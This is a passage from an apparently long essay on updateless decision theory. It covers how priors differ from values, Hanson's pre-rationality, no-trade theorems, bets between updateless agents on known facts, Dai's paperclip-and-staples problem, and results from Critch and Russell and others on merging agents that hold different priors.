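Hal Finney, another member of the list, objected that the weights concern what people will experience, and that someone who bets only with an unlikely outcome in mind will usually regret it. Dai answered that evolution would soon remove such people if there were only one universe. But if all universes exist, he said, they do very well in the ones they care about, just as Finney does in the ones he cares about. Finney thought the two cases were not symmetric, because people are more likely to find themselves in universes of greater weight. Dai replied that people can care about things they will never observe, as they do when they write wills.

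Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) compares four interpretations of probability. In the first, only one possible world is real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one it is. In the second, all possible worlds are real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one the agent is in. In the third, reality comes in degrees, and probabilities measure how real each world is. In the fourth, all possible worlds are real, and probabilities express how much the agent cares about each. Dai found all four arbitrary but leaned towards the fourth, because people are perhaps "allowed" to have arbitrary values.

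Expected utility allows this reading because each term in the sum is a probability multiplied by a utility, and only the product affects what the agent does. The sceptic, with a prior of 0.05 for tails, behaves like an agent that considers the coin fair but values a dollar on tails at one nineteenth of a dollar on heads. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai traces the form of the sum to the Independence axiom, which requires that an agent's preferences about what happens in one possible world do not depend on what happens in others. The axiom holds even in counterfactual mugging, where a single act changes the outcomes in two worlds but the agent still values each outcome separately. It allows the agent to add up its values world by world, but it does not determine which factor in each product is the belief and which is the value.

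On Dai's reading, neither agent in the mugging has made an error. Aumann's theorem does not apply to them, and exchanging priors would not bring them to agree. Learning that another person assigns a different probability to rain is a reason to reconsider one's own, because that person may have noticed something, but learning that someone cares more about a certain world is not a reason to reconsider how much one cares about it.

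A commenter on Dai's 2009 post thought that this licensed wishful thinking. If no fact settles which world is real, the commenter argued, people could drop the simplicity prior that science uses, under which horrible things may happen to them, and adopt a more pleasant prior under which everything works out. Dai replied that people don't do this because the pleasant prior isn't the one they have. They also care about worlds where things go badly, and want to make those better. For the same reason, they don't change their utility functions to assign infinite utility to everything, although in principle they could. Dai then asked whether the commenter, given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, would put all their money into lottery tickets. If not, Dai said, they already cared more about simple worlds. The commenter agreed that this was a good point.

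The objection also confuses caring about a world with liking it. An agent that gives a branch a large weight would rather gain a dollar there than elsewhere, but it need not hope that the branch comes about. An agent also gains little by putting its weight on worlds where everything goes well whatever it does, because those worlds add the same amount to every option. The relative weights of the remaining worlds still determine its choice.

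In the reply, Dai explains why someone with ordinary concerns would not trade them for others, but gives no reason to call an agent mistaken if it cared from the start mainly about worlds in which its lottery tickets win. Dai thinks people can argue about values, but that such arguments are generally much weaker than arguments about rationality. The dispute between the optimist and the sceptic would then resemble a moral disagreement, which they can discuss but not settle by experiment.

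### Hanson on the origins of priors

The economist Robin Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, treats priors as beliefs that can go wrong. Hanson starts from the fact that something must have caused an agent to have its prior. If you learned that an experiment on your brain had convinced you that fleas sing, you might well think it irrational to keep believing it. Hanson asks what an agent would have to believe about the origin of its prior to keep it.

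To make this precise, he gives each agent a pre-prior, a set of probabilities for both the state of the world and the priors that the agents will receive. The pre-priors of different agents may differ. Each must only satisfy a condition that Hanson calls pre-rationality:

qᵢ(E | p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

where qᵢ is agent i's pre-prior, p₁ to pₙ are the priors that the n agents receive, and E is any ordinary event. If the agent starts with its pre-prior and learns who received which prior, it should arrive at the probabilities in its own prior.

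Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Suppose one of them thinks that their priors could equally well have been switched, whether or not the universe is finite. Then a finite universe is just as likely given the actual assignment of priors as given the reverse. By the condition, the first probability is the astronomer's own prior for a finite universe, and the second is the prior they would have had after the switch, which is their colleague's. The two priors must therefore be equal. To keep disagreeing, each astronomer must believe that the process that produced their own prior tracked the truth, and that the other's prior tracks it only to the extent that it correlates with their own. This is hard to believe if the priors came from genes, since the same laws of inheritance apply to all siblings.

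If Hanson is right, the optimist and the sceptic cannot dismiss their difference as an accident of design. Dai's *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality* gives an example of such an accident, in which a programmer tosses a coin to decide whether an AI will assign heads a probability of 0.6 or 0.4 on a later, independent toss. Pre-rationality requires the AI to believe that the later toss has a 0.6 probability of heads if it was given the first prior, and 0.4 if it was given the second. Independence would make these two probabilities equal, so the AI can satisfy the condition only by believing that the tosses are correlated, even though the programmer assures it that they are not.

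Hanson suggested that the AI should change its prior to whatever the condition requires. Dai replied that this changes nothing, because an AI with the 0.6 prior also uses 0.6 in its pre-prior and so gets the same prior back. The only problem is what it would have believed if the programmer's coin had landed the other way. Another commenter doubted that this is always a fault. An AI built by a sensible owner may know that a superstitious owner would have given it absurd beliefs about lottery tickets, and may reasonably dismiss those beliefs as mistaken. Hanson accepted that such an AI is not pre-rational by his definition. He said he mainly wanted to show that people who all accept that none of them is crazy cannot agree to disagree.

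An updateless agent that learns its prior came from a coin toss treats this as one more observation and uses that prior to decide how to respond. If the prior treats the designer's toss as independent of the predictor's, learning the result of the designer's toss does not change the odds that the predictor's landed tails. Hanson's argument may give designers a reason not to choose priors at random, but it does not give the finished agent a reason to abandon its own. In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Demski shares Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with the AI in Dai's example, but asks how a condition on pre-priors could influence an agent without one. Hanson answered that he was proposing one more constraint on rationality, and that it was too much to demand a method for becoming fully rational from any starting point.

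In *Reflections on Pre-Rationality*, Dai objects that Hanson's reasoning proves too much. Genes and upbringing shape values as well as beliefs, so if agents should treat their priors as information about how nature made them, they should apparently treat their utility functions the same way, and would all end up with the same values. Hanson replies that beliefs are about the world and values are about the agent, so if the agent changes and the world does not, its values may reasonably change but its beliefs should not. Dai agrees that preference has objective and subjective parts but doubts that this division matches the one between the prior and the utility function. Demski is sympathetic to Hanson's view here, because two people who find that they differ only through genetic chance could sensibly average their beliefs, but averaging their values seems unreasonable.

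In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson later granted that one can rescale probabilities and utilities together without changing any decision, but he maintained that calling an event unlikely means something different from calling it unimportant. This is convincing when the agents disagree about whether a coin has two heads, because there is a fact for their beliefs to match, but inspecting the coin can end that dispute. In Demski's repeated mugging, both agents know how the only toss came out, so the weight they still give to tails no longer guides any forecast. It only determines how they trade off dollars in the heads case against dollars in the tails case, much as a degree of concern would. One can still say that the optimist and the sceptic once held different beliefs about the toss, and that one of those beliefs may have been better founded. Heads was 1.9 times as likely under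 the sceptic's prior as under the optimist's, which is weak evidence in the sceptic's favour, but the optimist can accept that and keep paying.

### A single rational prior

If Harsanyi's defence of the common prior is right, only one prior is rational for agents that have observed nothing, and at least one of the two agents in the mugging is irrational, even if it has calculated correctly. Their dispute would then have a right answer. Hanson remarks that some people simply declare that priors must be common, and that even a long search turns up few arguments for or against this.

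The main difficulty is finding the prior in question. An agent that knows nothing may be unable to make the obvious choice, which is to give every possible world equal weight. Dai points out that there may be one possible world for each whole number, and equal weights for infinitely many worlds add up to either zero or infinity, not one. A prior that favours simple worlds avoids this problem, but it depends on the universal Turing machine that defines simplicity. This dependence matters less for updating agents. The priors that two such machines define differ by at most a constant factor for any sequence of observations, so agents that use them will come to make similar forecasts. Updateless agents can carry the same factor into every trade-off between branches, where no amount of evidence will reduce its effect.

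Demski looks for a standard for priors that allows more than one rational prior but doesn't allow just any. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an imaginary opponent insists that priors are subjective and that an agent has no choice but to trust its own. Demski answers that anyone who applies updateless decision theory to a problem already assumes more than this. People who say that an updateless agent should pay in counterfactual mugging assume that a prior of one half describes the coin correctly, even though the coin landed one way. They can't be judging the prior by its accuracy, because the most accurate prior would have given the actual result a probability of one.

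Demski's own criterion for a fair coin is that the toss fits naturally into a sequence of tosses that comes out close to half heads and contains no other pattern the agent could exploit. This criterion would count against the sceptic's 0.05 if the predictor's coin behaved like other coins. It helps much less with Lizard World, which does not belong to any sequence the agents could examine.

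## Bets between updateless agents on facts already known

If two agents give different odds on a coin toss, they can find a bet that both expect to gain from. Updating agents have to make the bet before they see the coin land. The optimist and the sceptic from the mugging are updateless and keep ranking policies by their old odds, so they can still bet on the toss after both have seen heads.

### The no-trade theorem

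Agents with a common prior have little reason to bet with each other, even if their information differs. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) describes a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. The trader could speculate on the report, but anyone willing to take the other side may also have private information.

Their no-trade theorem has four conditions. No trader likes risk for its own sake. The traders' holdings are already Pareto-optimal by their priors, so before any information arrived, no further deal would have looked better to one of them without looking worse to another. Their beliefs are concordant, meaning they agree how likely each piece of evidence would be in each state of the crop. When they trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that no trader would prefer not to trade.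 Under these conditions, every trader is indifferent between trading and not trading, and traders who are strictly averse to risk do not trade.

The proof uses the set S from Aumann's theorem, now built from every trader's cells. If it is common knowledge that all the traders are willing to trade, each is willing in every one of its cells within S. Before receiving any information, each would therefore have accepted a contract to carry out the trade if the true state lay in S and to do nothing otherwise. If any trader strictly preferred this contract to its starting holdings, the contract would be a Pareto improvement, which contradicts the assumption that the starting holdings were Pareto-optimal.

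Milgrom and Stokey give an example with a signal that takes a value from 1 to 5. An event is likely if the signal is 1 or 4, unlikely if it is 2 or 5, and as likely as not if it is 3. The first trader learns only which of the sets {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} contains the signal. The second learns only which of {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5} contains it. If the signal is 3, the first trader gives the event a probability of 2/3 and the second gives it 1/3, so a bet at even money looks good to both.

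But the second trader would refuse to bet against the event after signal 1. So if the first trader knows the signal is 1 or 2, the second trader's acceptance would mean it is 2, and the first trader should refuse. By similar reasoning, the second trader should refuse after learning that the signal is 4 or 5. That leaves only signal 3, after which the bet is worth nothing to either of them, so they won't make it if they are even slightly averse to risk.

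Each trader in the proof judges by its own prior, so the theorem does not require equal priors. Different priors matter because they affect whether the starting holdings are Pareto-optimal. Agents with a common prior and no risks to insure have no reason to bet on a coin, but the optimist and the sceptic do, so the theorem doesn't apply to them until they have made all the bets they want. Even then, new evidence can start them trading again if they interpret it differently. Milgrom and Stokey show that a public announcement is guaranteed not to cause further trade only if all traders agree on its likelihood ratios.

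Morris's *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (1994) characterises the beliefs that rule out trade when priors differ. It distinguishes three times at which an arrangement can be judged efficient or not: before anyone has information, when each agent has its own information, and when everything is known. Updating agents may judge the same arrangement differently at each time, but only the first matters for an updateless agent.

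*Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) proves that a set of agents has a common prior exactly when there is no bet for which it is always common knowledge that all of them expect to gain. A common prior here is any single prior that could have produced all the agents' posteriors, whether or not anyone ever held it. The proof treats the priors that could have produced one agent's posteriors as a set of points. If two agents' sets don't overlap, a plane separates them, and this plane defines a bet from which both agents expect to gain.

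Suppose the optimist and the sceptic were updating agents who had seen the coin. Both would be certain of how it landed. Any prior could have produced those posteriors, so the two agents' sets of priors are the same and no such bet exists. Before the toss, each agent's set contains only its actual prior. Because the two priors differ, a bet exists, and for updateless agents it still exists after the toss.

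Agents whose priors differ only slightly can expect only small gains from betting with each other. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* defines a distance δ between a group of agents and the nearest case with a common prior. It can never be common knowledge that every agent expects to gain δ times the largest payoff in the bet. Hellman also proves that this distance can only shrink as the agents get more information. That result is about posteriors, so it is no reason to expect updateless agents to run out of opportunities to bet.

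Economists do not always assume that the stage before players receive any information really occurred. *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (Hellman and Pintér, 2025) notes that in some models players actually start from that stage, while in others it is "at most a fiction" that helps describe their current beliefs. The paper extends a theorem related to Samet's to infinitely many states, and constructs examples in which neither a single prior nor a set of priors can represent the consistency of the players' beliefs. For updateless agents, the earlier stage is more than a convenience because they still choose by the priors they held then.

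### The terms of a deal

Suppose agent A gives something up in branch X in return for a gain in branch Y, while agent B gains in X and gives something up in Y. By A's prior, the deal is an improvement if

P_A(Y) × (A's gain in Y) > P_A(X) × (A's cost in X)

Rearranging this gives A's condition for accepting:

A's prior odds of X to Y < (A's gain in Y) / (A's cost in X)

B pays in the opposite branch, so its condition runs the other way:

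B's prior odds of X to Y > (B's cost in Y) / (B's gain in X)

If the deal only moves money between the agents, A's cost in X equals B's gain in X, and B's cost in Y equals A's gain in Y. Both right-hand sides then equal the rate at which the agents exchange dollars in Y for dollars in X. A accepts any rate above its own odds, and B accepts any rate below its own. If their odds differ, the agent with the lower odds on X can take A's part, and both will accept any rate between the two odds. If their odds are equal, no rate suits both.

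The optimist's odds of heads to tails are 1 and the sceptic's are 19. The optimist could therefore agree to pay $100 on heads in return for $500 on tails, a rate of 5. By the optimist's prior this is worth

0.5 × $500 − 0.5 × $100 = $200

and by the sceptic's it is worth

0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $500 = $70

These sums treat every dollar as equally valuable. A risk-averse agent values an extra dollar less in a branch where it is already rich, so it should multiply its odds on X by the value of an extra dollar in X relative to one in Y. As two such agents raise their stakes, their adjusted odds converge, and they stop when the odds are equal. They have then reached the Pareto-optimal position that the no-trade theorem requires.

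Agents with equal odds can still have a reason to deal if they do more than move money around. Suppose each unit that A gives up in X is worth k units to B, and each unit that B gives up in Y is worth m units to A. If they can choose how much each gives, they can find acceptable terms exactly when

A's odds < k × m × B's odds

If A and B have the same odds on X, this holds when k × m is greater than 1. Disagreement makes the deal easier to reach if A's odds on X are lower than B's, because each agent then gives a lower probability than the other does to the branch in which it has to pay. If A's odds are higher, disagreement makes the deal harder to reach.

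Some deals, such as insurance, don't require the parties to disagree. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes such a deal between the United States and China before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would rapidly accelerate technological progress. Each country has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If both countries value resources logarithmically, this gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to split the resources would give each country 5,000.

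The example assumes that the two powers agree on the odds. If both put the American chance of winning at 95 percent, they can still find an uneven split that both prefer to the gamble. But if each puts its own chance at 95 percent, the gamble is worth about 6,300 units to each, and no division of 10,000 units can give both that much. Their disagreement prevents the deal because each is too confident that it would win and have to share.

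### Who pays after losing

Suppose the optimist and the sceptic both update, and the coin has landed heads. The optimist now knows that the $500 will never come, so it has no reason to agree to the bet. If it had agreed before the toss, it would pay only because of a contract, concern for its reputation, or something else that binds it. Forethought says of deals that depend on shared uncertainty, "We make them early, or never." Even an early deal between great powers might not hold, because the winner could gain by breaking it. Forethought suggests possible remedies, including growing in small steps so that each side can retaliate, and building AI systems to enforce the terms.

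If both agents are updateless, the policy of paying is still worth $200 to the optimist. It therefore pays $100 on heads without a court or an escrow account to enforce the bet, just as the sceptic would have paid $500 on tails. Even if they first meet after both have seen heads, the sceptic can propose the bet and the optimist can accept, as long as each would have kept to the same terms on tails.

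After seeing the result, the optimist still wants the rate to be as close to 19 as possible and the sceptic wants it close to 1, whichever way the coin landed. They still have to settle on the same rate for both branches.

The optimist's willingness to pay depends on what it expects of the sceptic. If the sceptic would have paid $500 on tails whatever the optimist did on heads, the optimist does better by keeping its $100. It also keeps the money if the sceptic would never have paid. Paying makes sense only if the sceptic's payment on tails depends on a reasonably accurate judgement of what the optimist would do on heads. Let d be the amount by which paying on heads raises the probability that the sceptic pays on tails. The optimist pays if

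0.5 × d × $500 > 0.5 × $100

so d must be greater than 0.2. If the coin had landed tails, the sceptic would have needed a value of more than about 0.26 for the corresponding effect of its own payment. In the mugging, a reliable predictor supplied this connection. Here the agents have to supply it themselves, perhaps by reading each other's source code or by knowing that they reason in the same way.

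### If one agent updates

An updateless agent is not bound to pay a counterparty that would have refused to pay if it had lost. If the sceptic updates on the result of the toss, it will collect $100 on heads but would have kept its $500 on tails. An updateless optimist who knows this expects nothing in return for paying, so it refuses.

An updating sceptic can solve this problem by signing a binding contract before the toss. The optimist does not have to sign, because it will pay anyway if it expects the contract to hold. Committing after the toss is too late, because if the coin lands heads, the sceptic might be willing to swear that it would have paid on tails, but swearing this cannot change what it would have done.

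An agent that plans to become updateless faces a similar deadline. In *Acausal trade*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) accepts that a sensible agent would prepare for a future counterfactual mugging by changing itself into one that pays. But an agent that first hears of such deals when it already knows it has lost gains nothing by paying, because that would be like buying insurance for the other side after the uncertainty had gone.

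Armstrong applies this to an agent that learns it might have existed with different values. Before either possible agent existed, a deal to promote each other's values might have benefited both. But the actual agent never had a chance to make the deal, and from its first moment it can only lose by honouring it. Armstrong allows exceptions, for example if the agent might be a simulation that someone is using to settle the terms, or if it cares about worlds in which it never existed.

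This argument is about whether to become updateless, and it would not persuade an agent that already judges by an earlier prior. It does show a practical limit, though, since an agent that becomes updateless just after seeing heads will honour bets on later tosses but not on that one.

### Offers made after the result

An agent willing to pay for bets on known facts may seem easy to defraud. Suppose a stranger watches the coin land heads, then asks the optimist for $100 and claims that he would have paid $500 on tails. In fact, he approaches people only after seeing a result that lets him collect, so he would have paid nothing on tails.

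The optimist's policy of paying him costs $100 on heads and brings nothing on tails, so by its prior it is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $0 = −$50

The optimist refuses because the offer loses money in every branch where the stranger makes it. The sceptic would refuse too, as would any other agent whose prior gives heads a positive probability. A fraud could also ask for $100 after either result, claiming each time that he would have paid if the coin had landed the other way. The policy of paying him is then worth −$100.

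The agent can refuse these offers without updating on the coin, by considering what the stranger would have done on tails. His own account of that is weak evidence. Suppose that by the optimist's prior, only one in ten of the strangers who would make this offer on heads would pay on tails. The policy of accepting is then worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $500 − 0.5 × $100, or −$25. More than one in five would have to be honest for the policy to be worth adopting. The agent can also make its policy depend on evidence, for example by paying only strangers whose conduct it can check.

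Even a completely honest broker can make money from the disagreement. Suppose the optimist pays the broker $100 on heads and receives $200 on tails, while the sceptic receives $80 on heads and pays $1,000 on tails. By their own priors, the optimist values its contract at $50 and the sceptic values its own at $26. The broker makes $20 on heads and $800 on tails. Updating agents with different priors also offer brokers such a profit, but only until they see the result. Updateless agents would still accept both contracts after seeing heads, so the broker could collect the $20, provided they trust that it would have paid on tails.

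Neither agent regards this as exploitation, since each prefers its contract to having none. They could do better by dealing with each other directly and keeping the broker's share. The optimist has lost $100 for nothing if only dollars in the branch that occurred count, but the same is true of anyone who pays in a counterfactual mugging.

### Losing the same bet every week

The optimist and the sceptic could repeat their bet on the original toss every week. As in Demski's repeated mugging, the optimist would lose $100 each time and still value each payment at $200.

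When the agents bet on a fresh toss each week, the range of rates that both would accept narrows as their forecasts converge. For the coin of unknown bias, the range is 1 to 19 at first and 1 to 4 after ten tosses, five of them tails. For a bet on a single past toss, the range stays as wide as it was at the start.

An updateless agent may nevertheless stop paying because its losses add up. Suppose the optimist has $10,000 and no other income, and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth. Its policy can limit how many weeks it takes part. After n weeks, it would have 10,000 − 100n dollars if the coin landed heads and 10,000 + 500n dollars if it landed tails. With even prior odds, the best limit maximizes the product of these two amounts, which happens at 40 weeks. The optimist then stops with $6,000, whereas on tails it would have had $30,000. It could have chosen this limit before the toss,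 and seeing heads each week doesn't affect it.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggests another reason to stop. Demski describes an approach, proposed by Scott Garrabrant and another contributor, in which an agent's hypotheses about the world bargain over its policy. They could agree to give up $100 in one branch for a larger sum in another without agreeing to do so an unlimited number of times. Demski has not worked out the details and notes that in a single mugging, the branch that pays gets nothing from the bargain.

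Demski also considers a rule under which an agent updates on every fact after a delay. Such an agent would pay for a while and then stop. If the sceptic foresaw that the optimist would update on the toss after fifty weeks, it would have no reason to pay on tails beyond that point. Demski offers the rule mainly to show what updateless agents may fail to learn, and does not firmly endorse it.

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* pointed out that ordinary Bayesian agents can also lose repeatedly because of a bad prior. Someone who starts out fairly sure that a god rewards people after death for not eating apples may avoid apples for life and never observe anything that counts against the belief. But that person still expects the reward, whereas the optimist knows that the coin landed heads and that it will never receive the $500.

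### Paperclips and staples

*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, which Dai posted in 2012, applies this kind of deal to a fact of mathematics. An agent that wants only paperclips wakes up in control of the universe. A predictor explains that it calculated the millionth digit of π and found it to be odd, so it made a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples and put the agent in charge. If the digit had been even, the predictor would have made a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and put an agent that wants only staples in charge.

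The paperclip maximiser checks the digit, which is indeed odd. A staples maximiser then asks it to hand over the universe. It argues that before either knew the digit, both would have wanted to commit to giving each other control. With even odds on the digit, the exchange offered each a half chance of 10²⁰ of its favourite objects instead of a half chance of 10¹⁰.

In the terms used above, the paperclip maximiser is A and an odd digit is X. Its gain in Y is 10¹⁰ times its loss in X, so it agrees if its prior odds of odd to even are less than 10¹⁰. The staples maximiser agrees if its odds are more than 10⁻¹⁰. If both have priors of one half, both conditions hold easily. Two updateless agents that trust each other to act on the same reasoning will make the exchange, and the paperclip maximiser will give up the only paperclips it could have had.

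Unequal priors make little difference unless they are extreme. If each agent gave itself a 99 percent chance of ending up in control, both would still agree to the exchange. But if the paperclip maximiser's prior gave an even digit a probability of only 10⁻¹², it would expect 10⁸ paperclips from the exchange and almost 10¹⁰ from keeping control. It would therefore keep refusing, however well the two agents understood each other.

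If they can divide the universe, even this disagreement need not prevent a deal, though the difference in priors changes the terms. The paperclip maximiser could offer 0.1 percent of its universe in return for the whole of the other one. By its prior, it would give up about 10⁷ paperclips and gain 10⁸. A staples maximiser with even odds would gladly accept, since it would expect to gain 5 × 10¹⁶ staples and give up 5 × 10⁹.

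The huge numbers make agreement unusually easy. Suppose whoever is in control can make only twice as many of the other agent's objects as of its own. The full exchange then suits the paperclip maximiser only if its prior for an odd digit is below 2/3, and the staples maximiser only if its prior is above 1/3. They cannot agree on any division if each gives itself a 75 percent chance of control, but both strongly favour the exchange if each gives itself a 25 percent chance.

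Dai's main question, however, is whether to treat a digit of π like a coin toss. Unlike a coin, which could have landed the other way, the millionth digit of π is odd in every possible course of events. If an agent should honour deals it would have made before calculating that digit, Dai asks, should it also honour deals it would have made before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2?

One commenter initially argued that the paperclip maximiser should keep control. On this view, both agents can calculate the digit and should use that shared knowledge when they coordinate, so the staples maximiser has nothing to offer. Another participant asked what the paperclip maximiser would do if it heard about the situation before it could calculate the digit and could rewrite itself at that point. Rewriting itself to hand over control would raise its expected number of paperclips from 5 × 10⁹ to 5 × 10¹⁹. The first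 commenter switched sides more than once and finally admitted not knowing the right answer.

Another argument treats the commitment as a choice about a successor program. An AI that does not yet know the digit writes a program that will later face the request to pay. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked, which amounts to accepting or declining a bet on the digit. If the AI is willing to bet on unknown digits at all, it should accept good odds here too. Someone objected that the program could calculate the digit first and act on the result. But the program receives the request only if the digit is odd, so the calculation would give it no new information, and it would still have to pay or refuse. A follow-up post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, also concludes that the program should probably pay even when it has a proof of the digit.

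Armstrong disagrees, arguing that someone who hears of a deal that depends on 17 × 19 should work out that the product is 323 instead of committing to a policy based on a moment of doubt. This seems sensible for an agent that hasn't yet fixed its policy, since the calculation takes little effort and the deal may be a bad one. But it doesn't settle what an agent with a fixed prior should do about a digit that its prior left open.

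Whether a prior leaves the digit open depends on how much mathematics the agent had worked out by the time its prior was fixed. Two agents could easily differ here, even if they agree about every coin and every physical law. If the paperclip maximiser's designer had calculated the digit and built the answer into the prior, the agent would give an even digit a probability of zero and refuse the deal on any terms. A commenter on Dai's post thought an agent in this position should be pleased to find itself refusing, because its designers had been luckier than they deserved, but should still change itself to accept such deals in future.

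Another commenter asked how the predictor had chosen the digit. If it used a random device to pick a position in π and then built the universe corresponding to that digit, the agents should cooperate. If it searched for a position with an odd digit, whether they should cooperate depends on why it did so. A predictor that always looks for odd digits resembles the stranger who appears only after heads. With such a predictor, no staples maximiser would ever have controlled a universe it could give away, so the paperclip maximiser should keep its own.

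Dai meant the problem to inform a more practical choice. Two people building an AI together do not yet know how capable it will be or how efficiently it could serve each of their goals. They could agree now on how much weight to give each person's goals, or have the AI work out a bargain later, when it knows more. If their priors differ, fixed weights may leave both worse off, in their own judgment, than a policy that settles their bets as the evidence comes in. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows this with two people who disagree about the colour of a cake.

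## Merging two agents with different priors into one

Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines two AIs that find an alien safe with a combination lock. They may try to open it the next day, for $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 units of utility and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90 percent sure that it knows the combination, but because their priors differ, they believe in different combinations. They have until then to decide whether to merge into a single AI.

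If the two AIs stay separate, each tries its own combination, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying and only 2 from spending the dollar elsewhere. If they merge into an AI whose prior is the average of theirs, the new AI gives each combination a probability of 0.45. A try is then worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so the new AI doesn't try to open the safe. Both original AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

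Dai had earlier suggested that AIs might find it more efficient to merge than to trade. They would merge by handing their assets to a new AI that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. In the safe example, two AIs that follow standard decision theory would refuse to merge into a third that also follows it. Dai concluded that AIs acting for groups may not fit the standard idea of rationality.

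### Why no average works

Economists had already shown that the difficulty is not limited to one kind of average. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) consider a group that derives its beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its values only from their values. The group must share any beliefs on which its members all agree, and its choices must always be Pareto-optimal. They prove that only a dictatorial procedure for beliefs meets these conditions, which means the group adopts one member's probabilities and ignores everyone else's.

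*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) informally states a related theorem that Philippe Mongin proved in 1995. The members of a group all maximise expected utility, and so does an observer who combines their preferences into one ranking. The observer must also meet a unanimity condition, which is to prefer one option to another whenever every member does. If the members' beliefs and tastes differ enough, the observer has to copy either one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. Under a slightly stronger version of the unanimity condition, no such observer can exist.

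A case with two people shows where the conflict comes from. Let E be an event and let c and c′ be two outcomes. Plan a leads to c if E happens and to c′ if it does not, while plan b does the reverse. For anyone with prior P and utility function U,

EU(a) − EU(b) = [P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(c′)]

Alice thinks E more likely than not and prefers c, so both factors are positive for her. Bob thinks E less likely than not and prefers c′, so both are negative for him. The product is positive either way, so both prefer plan a. A merged agent with Alice's tastes and Bob's beliefs gets a negative product and chooses plan b, which neither of them wants.

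Averaging the beliefs doesn't help. In Mongin's setting, events can be divided as finely as one likes, so if the two priors differ at all, there is some event whose probability is just above one half for Alice and well below it for Bob. The average of their probabilities is below one half, so an agent with this average and Alice's tastes chooses plan b again.

One solution is to let the merged agent go against its members' unanimous preferences when their beliefs differ. Dietrich (2021) takes this approach in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* and asks what a group must do to behave like a single Bayesian agent, both when it chooses and when it learns. The group must average its members' utilities in the ordinary way but their probabilities geometrically. For two members with equal weights, this means taking the square root of the product of their probabilities for each state, then rescaling the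 results to add up to one.

Dietrich illustrates the reason with two gentlemen who are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1 and puts his own chance of winning at 85 percent. One values losing at −5 and the other, who is reckless, at 0. Both prefer fighting to not fighting, which is worth 0, but a group that averages their utilities and probabilities values the duel at −0.75. Both then learn that one of them lacks a superior weapon he might have had. If the group averages their updated probabilities, the duel is worth −0.19 and the group declines it. If the group instead conditions its old average on the news, the duel is worth 0.08 and the group fights. With geometric averages of the probabilities, averaging before or after conditioning gives the same answer.

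This advantage matters little to an AI that has replaced its members, because it never has to average their beliefs again. Geometric averaging would also do badly in the safe example. Dai's figure of 0.45 implies that each AI assigns zero probability to the other's combination. The geometric average of 0.9 and zero is zero, so the merged AI would be certain that both combinations were wrong.

### Critch and Russell's theorem

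Critch and Russell model two principals, who might be people, companies or states, building a machine to act for them. Each principal has a utility function and a prior over what the machine will observe and what its actions will bring about. The machine remembers everything it has observed and done. The principals want a joint policy that is Pareto-optimal when each judges it by its own prior. Critch and Russell do not look for a separate prior for the merged agent.

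The model assumes that each principal knows the other's prior and has already learned whatever it can from it. Mongin's example shows why this matters. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back, and both happen to draw white. Each assigns probability 0.1 to the number of white draws being even, because the other person probably drew black. Averaging their answers also gives 0.1, but if they talked, they would learn that the number is even. Critch and Russell's theorem applies to disagreements that remain after such conversations.

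The first step of the proof is geometric. Plot each joint policy as a point, with the expected utility for the first principal on one axis and for the second on the other. The machine can also make a random draw at the start to decide which of several policies to follow, and this gives the principals an average of the corresponding points. The available points therefore fill a convex polygon, a shape with no dents. If a policy is Pareto-optimal, its point lies on the upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the polygon without cutting into it. The slope of this line gives two weights, w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative, for which the policy maximises

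w₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × E₂[U₂]

where E₁ is the expectation by the first principal's prior and E₂ by the second's. Conversely, any policy that maximises such a sum with two positive weights is Pareto-optimal, because a change that helped one principal without hurting the other would raise the sum.

The second step breaks this sum up by what the machine observes. Suppose the machine has observed a history h and is considering an action a. The action contributes

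w₁ × P₁(h) × E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂ × P₂(h) × E₂[U₂ | h, a]

where P₁(h) and P₂(h) are the probabilities that the two priors gave to these observations, given what the machine had done. The machine therefore chooses as if its weights were now w₁P₁(h) and w₂P₂(h), so that

current ratio of weights = starting ratio × P₁(h) / P₂(h)

This is Bayes' rule for odds, with weights in place of probabilities. The machine uses each principal's own posterior to judge how well an action serves that principal, and it gives increasing weight to the principal whose prior better predicted what the machine observed. These shifts in weight are part of carrying out the policy that maximised the original sum, in which w₁ and w₂ were fixed.

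If the principals have a common prior, P₁(h) and P₂(h) are equal for every history, so the ratio of weights never changes and the machine always maximises the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. John Harsanyi had already proved this result, which economists often cite in support of adding up people's utilities. Critch and Russell recover it as the special case of equal priors.

### One agent with a strange utility function

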